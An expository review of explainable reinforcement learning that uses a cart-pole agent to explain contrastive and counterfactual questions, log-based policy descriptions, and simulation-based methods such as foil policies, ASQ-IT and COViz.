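# Asking a reinforcement learning agent what it would do and why it did not act otherwise

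## What it means to question a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a description of the new situation. Over many repetitions, it learns to take actions that lead to more reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to play games, drive cars and control robots. Training usually produces a neural network defined by a long list of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the agent steers left at a given moment.

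Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make trained agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, whose methods range from highlighting the inputs behind a decision to rewriting the whole agent as a set of rules. In some methods, a person asks when the agent does a certain thing, or why it did not do something else, and a program computes the answer. Someone first has to define what the question means in terms a computer can work with.

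### A pole on a cart

The cart-pole task, which Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983, is a small but complete reinforcement learning problem. In *Cart Pole*, the version in Gymnasium, a software library of standard test tasks, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track. At each time step the agent receives four numbers, which make up the state: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which the pole is turning. The agent must then choose one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. It earns a reward of 1 for every step. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The cart must move left to stay under a pole that is falling left, so a good agent pushes roughly in the direction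 of the fall.

The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It may assign one action to each state, or it may give each action a probability, in which case the agent draws at random: left 88 times in 100, say. Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return in the cart-pole task is the number of steps the pole stays up. With γ = 0.99, a perfect run of 500 steps has a return of about 99.

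The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For a pole that has just started to fall left, Q(s, right) is the estimated return from pushing right once and then following the policy. A competent agent may well recover from that one push, so Q(s, left) and Q(s, right) can be close even in a state where the agent always pushes left.

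Not every agent has Q-values. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter of the company's 2018 teaching text, describes two main approaches for agents that learn without a model of their environment. Q-learning agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), estimate Q-values and take whichever action scores highest. They learn by correcting one guess with another:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

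Suppose the agent values a push to the left at 40, makes the push, earns a reward of 1, and lands in a new state s′, where it values the best action at 45. With γ = 0.99, the corrected figure is 1 + 0.99 × 45 = 45.55. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 40 to 45.55, to about 40.6.

Policy-optimisation agents, such as those trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the action probabilities directly. Usually, the network gives each action a score and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The scores are not in units of reward, and adding 1,000 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If an agent pushes left with probability 0.88, nobody can work out from that number how many more steps the pole would stay up. To aid training, these agents usually learn to estimate how good each state is, but not how good each action is.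 Some hybrids, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), learn both a policy and Q-values. Comparing two actions may therefore take two look-ups in one agent but a simulation or a second model in another agent trained on the same task.

### Five kinds of question

| Question | For the cart-pole agent | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do A? | When do you push left? | The states in which the policy selects left, put into words |
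| What will you do when X holds? | What will you do when the pole is falling left? | The actions the policy selects across all states where X is true |
| Why A? | Why did you push left just now? | A cause of, or a reason for, one choice |
| Why not B? | Why did you not push right? | Something that separates pushing left from pushing right |
| What would have to differ for you to do B? | What would have to differ for you to push right? | A similar state in which the policy selects right |

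The question "When do you push left?" names an action and is answered with states, while "What will you do when the pole is falling left?" describes states and is answered with actions. Both depend on predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the pole is falling left", because a list of thousands of states, each written as four numbers, would not be useful to a reader. The answers also depend on which states are counted. A well-trained agent rarely lets the pole reach 11 degrees, so a rule that fits the states it visits may fail there, and its ordinary runs contain little evidence either way. Hayes and Shah's system has this problem because it answers from records of behaviour.

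Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, ranks questions by the reasoning they require, adapting Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". What-questions require only associations between observed events. How-questions, which for Miller include "what if" questions, require the answerer to change something and see whether the event still happens. Why-questions require the answerer to undo what happened and simulate alternatives. By this ranking, a log of states and actions can answer many "when" and "what" questions, but it has no record of actions the agent never took, such as a push to the right.

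The word "why" is itself ambiguous. Miller, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that it can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designer wanted them to be. A cart-pole agent asked why it pushed left could answer "because the network's output for left was larger" (how come) or "to keep the pole from falling" (what for). The what-for answer is more useful to most people, but it attributes an aim to the agent, and the network may or may not contain anything that corresponds to that aim.

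People ask "why" about an agent's habits as well as its single actions, but there is little research on explaining habits. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on single actions and 31 on everything else. None of the methods let a user pick out a recurring pattern and ask for its explanation. The paper's example is a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to a tenth of all requests, where the frequency needs explaining even though no single play is odd. A cart-pole agent could similarly drift towards the right-hand end of its track on every run, even though each push seems sensible on its own.

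### Fact and foil

Someone who asks why the agent pushed left usually expected it to do something else. One of the main findings of Miller's review, which drew on over 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy, is that people ask why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), even when they leave Q unspoken. The same fact needs different explanations for different foils. For example, if Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either.

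Those two terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) set out a test for such answers. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause that is present in the history of P and absent from the history of Q, a requirement later writers call the difference condition. Rachum and colleagues illustrate it with a barn fire. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but it fails the test because the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not burn. A lit cigarette thrown into the hay passes. For the cart-pole agent, gravity fails for the same reason as oxygen, since it acts on the pole whichever way the agent pushes. The pole's fall to the left is a better candidate, because the pole was not falling left on the occasions when the agent pushed right.

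Lipton's *Making a Difference* defends the condition against a looser one from David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would not explain the choice, yet it would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford. Answers about agents can fail in the same way. "I pushed left because that keeps the pole up" does not explain why the agent pushed left rather than right if a push to the right would also have kept the pole up.

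The condition is awkward to apply to a single action because it works best with two real cases, such as one barn that burned and another that did not. If the agent pushes left at step 40, there is no push to the right at that step whose history we could inspect. Lipton found the same problem with a thermometer. The rising temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell.

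One remedy is to choose a foil that did happen, and ask why the agent pushed left at step 40 but right at step 41. Another is to simulate the missing push and compare what follows. This compares effects, but the effect of a push cannot have caused the agent to choose it. Only an estimate of that effect, already present in the agent, could have done so. Lipton suggests that a contrastive question is often about how the past would have differed had the fact not occurred, with the foil determining which parts of the past to hold fixed. If an agent's choice depends only on the current state, the question becomes which other state would have led it to push right.

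### A different action or a different state

A contrast between actions can be read as a counterfactual about states, and the two are easy to confuse. Miller reserves "foil" for an alternative outcome and "counterfactual" for an alternative cause. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) makes a similar distinction. A contrastive explanation concerns why one outcome occurred instead of another, and a counterfactual explanation concerns how to alter the past to get another outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, define a counterfactual explanation as an input as similar as possible to the original for which the system makes the other decision. For an agent, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes this as a similar state in which the agent would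 take a different action.

Researchers do not agree on what "counterfactual" and "contrastive" mean. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) also treats the two as "very different concepts", but it defines a counterfactual as a prediction of what would happen from a different starting point, and a contrastive explanation as the change needed to reach a particular outcome. The second definition is close to what Gajcin and Dusparic call a counterfactual.

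In the cart-pole task, "A push to the right would have let the pole tip further" compares two actions in the actual state, while "Had the pole been falling right, the agent would have pushed right" keeps the policy and changes the state. A person needs both statements to learn what was wrong with pushing right here and when the agent would do it. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) combines the two approaches to answer "why not B?" It finds the values of the state variables under which the agent would choose B, follows the consequences of both actions through a causal model, and reports only the differences.

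Both forms work less well in larger tasks. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent in a grid of squares that must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. The agent turns right because it picked up the blue key some steps earlier. An explanation that used only the features of the current square would leave out that pickup, which is what a person most wants to hear about.

### Three sources of an answer

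Most methods answer questions about an agent by using a separate model of its behaviour. A researcher records the agent's states and actions, or runs it in simulation, and then summarises the record or fits a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the agent. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods at the time mimicked and simplified a complex agent, while few built a simple one from the start. Saulières lists 34 works that fit surrogates to policies, half of them using decision trees. The approach needs no access to the agent's internals, but the surrogate is a different object with its own errors. Gajcin and Dusparic describe how Coppens and colleagues trained a tree to imitate a deep agent in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to follow, and none matched the original agent's performance.

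A method can read quantities that the agent computes, without fitting anything: its Q-values, its action probabilities, or the change in its output when someone alters part of the input. Which of these exist depends on how the agent was trained. Gajcin and Dusparic caution that value estimates are inexact, because they are the agent's own approximations, and hard to compare between agents. A reply such as "left was worth 45 and right 41" may match what the network computed but still be wrong about what would happen to the pole.

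The remaining source is words that the agent produces. The cart-pole agent produces none, since it only chooses between left and right. A language model that acts in an environment can also write an explanation of why it acted, but that explanation is another output of the network, and its accuracy has to be tested separately. Experiments on self-reports try to do this. An explanation written in the first person is not always a self-report. For example, Gajcin and Dusparic reproduce a template by Sukkerd and colleagues in which an "I" weighs one objective against another, but a program fills in the blanks with reasons found by comparing the agent's policy with alternative policies.

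An answer from any of these sources can be right about what the agent does but wrong about how it chooses its actions. In an experiment that Gajcin and Dusparic recount, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the screen of an Atari game to indicate the move an expert would most likely make. The agent they trained on these screens played well. An observer could have described its moves in terms of the ball and the paddle, and might have predicted them accurately that way. But saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, revealed that the agent was relying on the added pixels.

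Miller makes a related distinction between explaining how a decision came about and justifying it, which means showing that it was a good one. "Pushing left keeps the pole up" may justify a push without describing anything in the network that led to it.

The cart-pole version of the Atari experiment would add a fifth number to the state, from a lamp that always shows which way the pole is falling. An agent could learn to follow the lamp and ignore the pole. The rule "it pushes left when the pole is falling left" would then hold in every ordinary run, so it would be good enough for predicting those runs. But if an engineer relied on the rule and disconnected the lamp, the pole would fall.

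## Answering from records of what the agent does

An engineer who cannot read a policy network can still record what the agent does in each state. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) uses such records to answer questions of the form "When do you do A?", "What will you do when X holds?" and "Why didn't you do B?" Because the answers come from behaviour, the same procedure works for very different controllers. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning (which stores a separate value for each action in each state) and deep reinforcement learning.

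### From a log to a sentence

A programmer first annotates the robot's code to mark which functions are actions and which variables make up the state. While the robot runs, a logging program uses these annotations to record each state, the action taken there and the state that followed. It assembles the records into a graph whose nodes are states and whose links are the transitions the robot made. Later work on policy graphs uses the same structure. From the graph, the system can look up the most frequent action in any recorded state and find which states are only a few steps apart.

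Taking only the most frequent action in each state discards how often the agent did something else. For example, a state where the agent pushed left 55 times and right 45 times counts as a "left" state. In the cart-pole task, a state consists of four continuous numbers and hardly ever recurs exactly, so someone has to group similar states before the counts mean much.

The people who set up the system also supply the predicates, each of which pairs a small test with a phrase. For the cart-pole agent, P could be true whenever the pole's turning speed is negative, with the phrase "the pole is falling left", and F could be true whenever the cart's position is below −1.8, with the phrase "the cart is at the far left". The agent never receives these predicates, which are a vocabulary for the answers. The answers can only include distinctions that someone has written a predicate for.

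The system matches each question to one of a few fixed templates, which determines the procedure it runs. For example, "When do you move left?" matches "When do you [action]?" To answer a "when" question, the system collects every state in which left is the most frequent action and represents each state by its predicate values. It then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true of those states and false of all others, and combines the phrases attached to the expression's predicates into a sentence.

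The shortening step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. It begins with one full description for every combination of predicate values in the target set. If two descriptions differ in a single predicate, the algorithm merges them and drops that predicate, since it makes no difference to the outcome. When no more descriptions can be merged, the algorithm picks the smallest set of merged descriptions that still covers every target.

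### Two predicates and three questions

Suppose the cart-pole agent pushes left only when the pole is falling left and the cart is not at the far left.

| Pole falling left (P) | Cart at far left (F) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | left |
| yes | yes | right |
| no | no | right |
| no | yes | right |

**"When do you move left?"** Only the first row is a target, so the expression starts as "P and not F". The second and third rows each differ from the first in one predicate, but the agent pushes right in both, so nothing merges. The answer is "I move left when the pole is falling left and the cart is not at the far left."

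If the person asks about moving right, the same procedure takes more steps because three rows are now targets. The second and fourth rows differ only in P, so they merge into "F". The third and fourth differ only in F, so they merge into "not P". The resulting answer is "I move right when the cart is at the far left or the pole is not falling left."

**"What will you do when the pole is falling left?"** The program now works in the opposite direction, collecting the states where the pole is falling left and looking up what the agent does in them. It finds two actions, so it describes the states in which the agent takes each one and answers, "I move left when the cart is not at the far left, and right when it is."

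**"Why didn't you move left?"** The person asks this when P and F are both true and the agent has just pushed right. The program searches the graph for nearby states in which left is the most frequent action, and finds states where P is true and F is false. It then looks for the shortest expression that is true of the current state and false of those neighbours. P is true of them all, so the expression needs only F, and the program answers, "I didn't move left because the cart is at the far left." Repeating the general rule for moving left would also be correct, but the person would have to work out which part of it failed.

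Restricting the search to nearby states keeps the answer short. Without this restriction, the expression would also have to rule out very different situations, many steps away, in which the agent pushed left. The comparison also avoids the difficulty Lipton's condition has with single actions, because it contrasts the push to the right with pushes to the left that the agent actually made.

This assumes that the log contains all four rows of the table. If the pole never fell left at the far left of the track during the recorded runs, the second row is missing. An algorithm that can treat a missing combination either way will merge it with the first row, because "P" is shorter than "P and not F". The answer becomes "I move left when the pole is falling left", which is wrong at the far left.

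### Overstatement and understatement

The agent can take different actions in two states that have identical predicate values. For example, it might push right although the pole is falling left and the cart is mid-track, because the cart is already moving left fast enough. P and F cannot express the cart's velocity, so no formula built from them can separate this state from the ones where the agent pushes left.

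Two quantities measure the damage. Overstatement is the part of the description that covers states where the agent does something else, and understatement is the set of states where the agent does take the action but the description leaves them out. Take a log of 1,000 states:

| Predicate values | States | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not F | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| neither P nor F | 300 | 30 | 270 |
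| F (with or without P) | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The answer "P and not F" covers 400 states, but the agent does not push left in 40 of them (10%). It also misses 30 of the 390 states where the agent does push left (about 8%). Widening the answer to "not F" would include those 30 states but raise the number of wrongly included states from 40 to 310. Adding a new predicate, "the cart is moving left fast", might fix the 40 errors, but each added predicate doubles the number of possible combinations.

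Error figures should accompany the answer, because a listener can't tell from the sentence alone whether the rule holds in nine states out of ten or in all of them.

### What Hayes and Shah tested

Hayes and Shah's test tasks included balancing a pole and working at a conveyor belt. For pole balancing, they compared the generated description of the policy with an expert's. This can reveal a description that is plainly wrong, but the agent may not have learned to balance the pole the way the expert describes. If the agent behaves unusually, a correct description of its policy should differ from the expert's.

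In the conveyor-belt task, the researchers planted a fault and used the system's answers to diagnose it. The "why didn't you" procedure suits this job. If a robot fails to pick up a part because a sensor never registered it, the answer should include the missing detection, and a technician can then check the sensor without reading any code.

The abstract describes the system as helping non-experts diagnose faults. The examples show that the system can produce such answers, but the paper contains no user study and does not measure how well people understand or use them.

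In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, a master's thesis with Ericsson, Iucci (2021) later applied the method to a warehouse robot that had learned to reduce the risk of harming people nearby. The resulting description of the policy mostly matched what Iucci expected. Together with a technique that splits the reward into parts, it also revealed weaknesses in the policy.

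### "What", but not "why"

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, call this work pioneering but object that it covers what the agent does and not why. The method presents correlations between states and actions without explaining them in terms of rewards or what the actions lead to. Their own method compares simulated consequences.

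Two of the three question templates do not ask why, so records of behavior may be enough to answer them. A person who wants to know when the robot moves left doesn't need to know why it does. Even a technician at the conveyor belt who asks "why didn't you" may only want to know which condition was missing. And if a policy depends only on the current state, the states in which the agent pushes left must differ from the others in some way, so a description of that difference is at least a candidate for a "how come" answer.

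The complaint about correlation is harder to answer. The lamp-following agent would get the same sentence about the pole as an agent that follows the pole. The records therefore strongly support "because the cart is at the far left" as a description of where the agent behaves differently, but only weakly as a claim about the cause. Testing the cause requires changing the cart's position, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes. The policy is usually available for this test, but the log alone cannot provide the result.

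Van der Waa and colleagues also argue that in larger problems the overview of predicates and actions becomes too big to understand. Asking about one action at a time gives the reader less to take in, but the computer still has to do the minimisation, and that problem proved harder to solve.

### The cost of more predicates

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts Hayes and Shah's queries to a team of robots under a single joint policy. Each added robot brings more variables, which can make the minimisation much slower. In one of the paper's examples, an aerial robot and two ground robots search for a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Six predicates record which of these each robot has detected or dealt with, so the three robots need 18 yes-or-no variables. The worst-case running time of the minimisation grows as 3ⁿ/ln n in the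 number of variables n. A fourth robot would bring n to 24 and multiply the bound by more than 600.

The plain adaptation answered a "when" question for three robots in 72 milliseconds, but for four robots in the same kind of task it had not finished after an hour. Its answers were also poor. Its answer about when the aerial robot rescues the victim included irrelevant conditions, such as whether a ground robot had detected the fire or the obstacle, and omitted that a rescue requires an aerial and a ground robot together.

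Boggess and colleagues added a filter that keeps only the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to the question. With the filter, the four-robot answer took 31 milliseconds. In a study, 116 people answered questions about the robots, getting 5.2 of 6 right on average with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. But the filter relies on domain knowledge that somebody has to supply in advance, such as the fact that rescuing a victim takes two kinds of robot. Part of the improvement therefore comes from information the designers provided, not from the record.

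Boggess and colleagues also changed the meaning of "when." They count a state as a target if the team ever took the action there, whereas Hayes and Shah count it only if that was the most frequent action. Under the looser rule, the answer includes a state even if the team performs a rescue on only one visit in fifty.

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, come from Hayes's own research group and are blunt about the original method. Its memory use and running time grow exponentially, which limits its use in the real world. They replace the minimisation with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each available predicate j gets a variable xⱼ, equal to 1 if the description uses it and 0 if not, and a cost cⱼ, such as the length of its phrase. The program minimises

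Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L ΣₖΣⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

while requiring that at least one chosen predicate cover every target state. Here vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j also covers state k on a list of states that the description should avoid, and L is a large penalty. In the terms used above, the requirement forbids understatement, while the penalty makes one kind of overstatement expensive without ruling it out.

The method was built for coaching people, where a rough description can be better than an exact one. A visitor leaving a burning building may not know where Conference Room 3 is, but can act on hearing that the north half is on fire. Tabrez and colleagues report that the formulation scales linearly with the number of predicates. But a combination such as "P and not F" must be listed as a separate predicate, and the covering problem remains hard in the worst case, so running time depends on the task and the solver.

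### Teams with no shared clock

A team with a single joint policy produces one log. In a decentralised team, each robot has its own policy, sees only its surroundings and acts without a common clock. One robot's log may show that it did task A before task C, and another's that it did task B, but neither log shows whether B came before or after C.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) give answers that show when the order of tasks is unknown. For each episode, their program draws a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows link one task to another only where the order is known. Suppose robot 2 completes A and then C, robot 4 joins it for C and then completes D, and robot 1 completes B alone. The arrows run from A to C to D. No path connects B and C, so the program records as uncertain whether B was completed before C.

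To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 complete C?", the program goes through many such diagrams and labels as targets the points where the two robots complete C. It then encodes the relevant predicates and runs Quine–McCluskey as before. It counts uncertain predicates as true during the minimisation to avoid dropping a possible requirement, then words them differently in the answer. The answer is that both robots must take part, A must be completed, and B *may* need to be completed.

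For a "why not" question, the user supplies the circumstances. If the user asks why the two robots don't complete C when only A is done, the program treats that situation as the target and contrasts it with the points where they did complete C. B is missing and its order is uncertain, so the program answers that B may need to be completed first. If the user asks a "what" question about the time after C, the program answers that D will follow and B may.

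This "may" means that the logs leave the order open, not that the order has some probability, and more episodes of the same kind may not settle it. The "must" can also mislead. Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram preserves every robot's own order of tasks, but only for one recorded episode. The record looks the same whether A always comes before C because A is nearer to the starting point or because C is impossible without A.

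The new answers were much shorter than those of a baseline that ran Hayes and Shah's method on each robot separately and pooled the results. For nine robots and seven tasks in search and rescue, a "when" answer used 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, compared with 54 for the baseline. The results were worse for a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where all 153 features in the answer were uncertain because the robots worked so independently that the logs established almost nothing about the order in which they acted.

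In a study with 21 people, the new explanations led to many more correct predictions for all three question types. The comparison put the baseline at a disadvantage because participants could answer "maybe", at least for a "why not" question, and the baseline explanations listed no uncertain conditions that would have pointed to that answer.

### Answering with video clips

All of these methods compress a record into a sentence about states or the order of tasks. Someone may want to see how the agent gets from one situation to another. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that answers a query with clips of the agent at work, and tested it on a simulated car on a four-lane highway. A user might ask for clips that start with the car in lane 1 and end with it in lane 4, then narrow the request to clips where it stays behind another car throughout.

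At first, users could type any request they liked, but their requests were too vague for a formal system. For example, in a version built on the game Frogger, one person wanted to see that "the Frog can hop away from vehicles". The final interface instead has drop-down menus of predicates for the first frame, the last frame and one constraint on what happens between them. The highway version still allows 30,000 different queries.

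The program translates each query into linear temporal logic over finite traces, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A request for clips in which a condition c holds from the start state s until the end state e becomes

(s ∧ c) ∧ X(c U e)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on" and U means "until". For the cart-pole agent, s and c could both be "the pole is falling left" and e "the cart is at the far left". The query would then find runs in which the pole keeps falling left until the cart reaches the edge of its range. A rule about single states, such as "P and not F", cannot express that.

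To find matching clips, the program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recorded frames in order and signals when they satisfy the formula. The clip ends at that frame, and a reversed automaton reads backwards from it to find the beginning. The search passes over the record at most twice and took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than building the automaton or producing the video.

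Amitai and colleagues also tested whether people could use it. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the results of 38. Participants matched queries with videos or written descriptions, choosing from four options. They did better than chance on all six questions, and about 90% were right on four of them. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint.

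A second study, with 13 graduate students, was closer to a real debugging job. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then began trying to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT to look for the trigger. The other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out important moments without input from the viewer.

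Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Their average scores were 1.9 and 1.4 on a three-point scale. The groups are too small to conclude much from this, and the paper's first author sat in on every session. The changes within each group are more informative. After watching two example videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Three of those four HIGHLIGHTS users then abandoned it for a broader, partly correct one, and HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they could not call up the clips they needed to test an idea. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first guess, and four of them improved their score.

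One ASQ-IT user tried to challenge the car by asking for clips that ended in a particular lane, hoping to see it manage the move or crash. The experimenter had to explain that this was impossible because the system returns only clips that satisfy the query. Clips in which the car tried to reach the lane and failed would never appear.

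## Answering by comparing consequences

When someone asks why the agent did not push right, a program can simulate that push, since it isn't in the recording. The program then compares the outcome with what follows a push to the left. The answer is the difference between the two outcomes, for example that pushing right would make the pole tip further or take longer to steady.

### Turning a question into a policy

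Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to a goal at the top right. Each step carries a small penalty, which is slightly larger for a step into forest. One area contains traps and a monster, which moves towards the agent as soon as the agent enters. Landing in a trap or next to the monster ends the run with a large penalty. The trained agent goes up and then right, and a user asks why it doesn't first go right as far as a wall and then up.

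The foil in this question is a rule for choosing actions, so it amounts to a policy of its own. A program could simulate this foil policy by forcing the agent to do exactly what the user described. Van der Waa and colleagues instead adjust the agent's values until it prefers the requested actions:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the trained agent's Q-values, and Q_I holds bonuses for the actions in the question. Their sum is Q_f, and the foil policy chooses actions from it the same way the agent normally chooses from Q_t. In the grid, "right" gets the bonus until a predicate indicates a wall on the right, and then "up" gets it.

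Suppose the cart-pole agent values a push to the left at 45 and a push to the right at 41. A bonus of 5 raises the value of right to 46, so the foil policy pushes right. A few steps later, the pole has tilted badly, and the agent values left at 30 and right at 12. The same bonus raises right only to 17, so the foil policy pushes left.

Van der Waa and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. The agent can take a detour if that lets it perform more of the requested actions later, and the simulation stays close to how the agent would really behave. But a user who wants to see what happens if the agent keeps pushing right may instead see a run in which it stops.

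Someone also has to translate the user's sentence into bonuses. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does a similar translation by writing the foil policy as code.

### How the bonus fades

The program learns Q_I in simulation, from an added reward for each requested action:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w(sᵢ, s_t) · [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

w(sᵢ, s_t) = exp(−(d(sᵢ, s_t) / σ)²)

Here s_t is the state the user asked about, sᵢ is a state reached later in the simulation, a_f is the requested action and a_t is the agent's own choice. The margin ε sets how strongly the foil policy favours the requested action. The bonuses have their own discount factor, γ_f, which sets how much weight the foil policy gives to later chances to perform the requested actions.

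The weight w is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function of the distance d between the two states. It equals 1 at the starting state, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. As the agent moves away, the foil policy turns back into the trained one. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore recommend simulating at least 3σ steps.

That recommendation treats steps and distance as interchangeable, which suits a walk across a grid. But a cart-pole agent that balances well stays close to where it started, so the bonus might hardly fade. The size of the bonus matters too. If it starts at 5, shrinks in proportion to w and has to overcome a constant gap of 4, it becomes too small to do so at about half of σ.

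The published formula does not always produce the intended bonus. The bracket subtracts the reward for the agent's own action from the reward for the requested one, so the bonus becomes a penalty whenever the requested action earns less. In the cart-pole task the difference is always zero, because every step earns 1 whichever way the agent pushes. Van der Waa and colleagues say that setting γ_f to 0 should force the requested action, but in the formula this multiplies the whole reward by zero. To work, the bonus must be larger than the gap between the two Q-values, as in the example with 45 and 41.

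### From two paths to an answer

The program next runs the trained policy and the foil policy from the same state. It needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A simulated game already includes one, but engineers may have to train one for a physical robot.

As in Hayes and Shah's system, classifiers translate the states into predicates such as "next to a trap". The program also translates actions into outcomes, such as "in the forest" or "at the goal", and marks each as good or bad. It then reports what happens on the agent's path but not on the foil's.

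Suppose the agent's route crosses the forest and reaches the goal, while the foil route ends beside the monster. A list of what is found only on the agent's route includes the forest and the goal but omits the monster, which is probably what the user most needs to hear about. The method can also list what is unique to each route, so that the monster is included.

When an action can have several results, the program may follow the most probable one at each step. This gives a single path for each policy, but that path can leave out dangers. If the agent walks past ten traps with a 5% chance of slipping into each, it has about a 40% chance of falling into one of them, but the most probable path shows no fall. As an alternative, Van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain, which keeps the probabilities of the other results.

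A learned transition model is usually trained on the agent's own runs, but the foil policy leads to states that the agent does not visit. The model's predictions are therefore likely to be less accurate for the foil policy than for the agent's own.

### Which explanations people preferred

In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid agent and asked which one better helped them understand its behaviour. Some explanations covered only the next action, and others covered a whole policy. Some listed every consequence, while others listed only what distinguished the agent's choice from the second-best option. Participants then said which properties had influenced them. They favoured explanations that covered policies and gave a lot of information.

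The researchers note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The preference for plenty of information also conflicts somewhat with their reason for using contrasts, which was to limit how much the user has to read. The pilot did not test whether reading an explanation helped anyone predict the agent's behavior, and the researchers left trials on complex tasks to future work.

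In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested how well people use contrastive explanations. Participants memorised a simple rule for how a player called Alice moves through a maze, then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another player, Bob. One version of the tree gave Bob's action in every branch, and the other had "same as Alice" wherever the two players agreed.

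The 51 people who passed the practice questions answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. The contrastive tree gave no significant advantage even when it had half as many branches as the complete tree. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition.

These participants had to keep someone else's rule in mind, whereas a person who asks "why not B?" has already thought of B. The trees also described actions, not consequences. The experiment counts against assuming that a contrast is always easier to follow, but for these reasons it does not refute van der Waa and colleagues' approach.

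### Showing both outcomes on screen

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a program that shows the outcomes of the agent's chosen action and an alternative in one video. Viewers compare the outcomes themselves instead of reading a description.

The program runs an agent that drives on a simulated highway. At each state, it saves the simulation and forces the agent to take its second-best action. The agent then follows its normal policy for a few steps (seven in the user studies), after which the program restores the saved state and continues with the action the agent preferred. The video shows the alternative path as a red rectangle that starts around the agent's green car and moves away from it.

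COViz can do this at every step, so it has to select which moments to show. It scores each state s by how good the two end points are, according to the agent's own estimates V:

importance(s) = |V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

The studies used the four highest-scoring moments for each agent. Amitai and colleagues had first tried choosing states with a large gap between the Q-values of different actions. The two cars in those videos moved almost identically, because the agent steered straight back to its original path after the forced action. A cart-pole agent might similarly follow a forced push to the right with a push to the left. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one, which would bring COViz closer to a foil policy.

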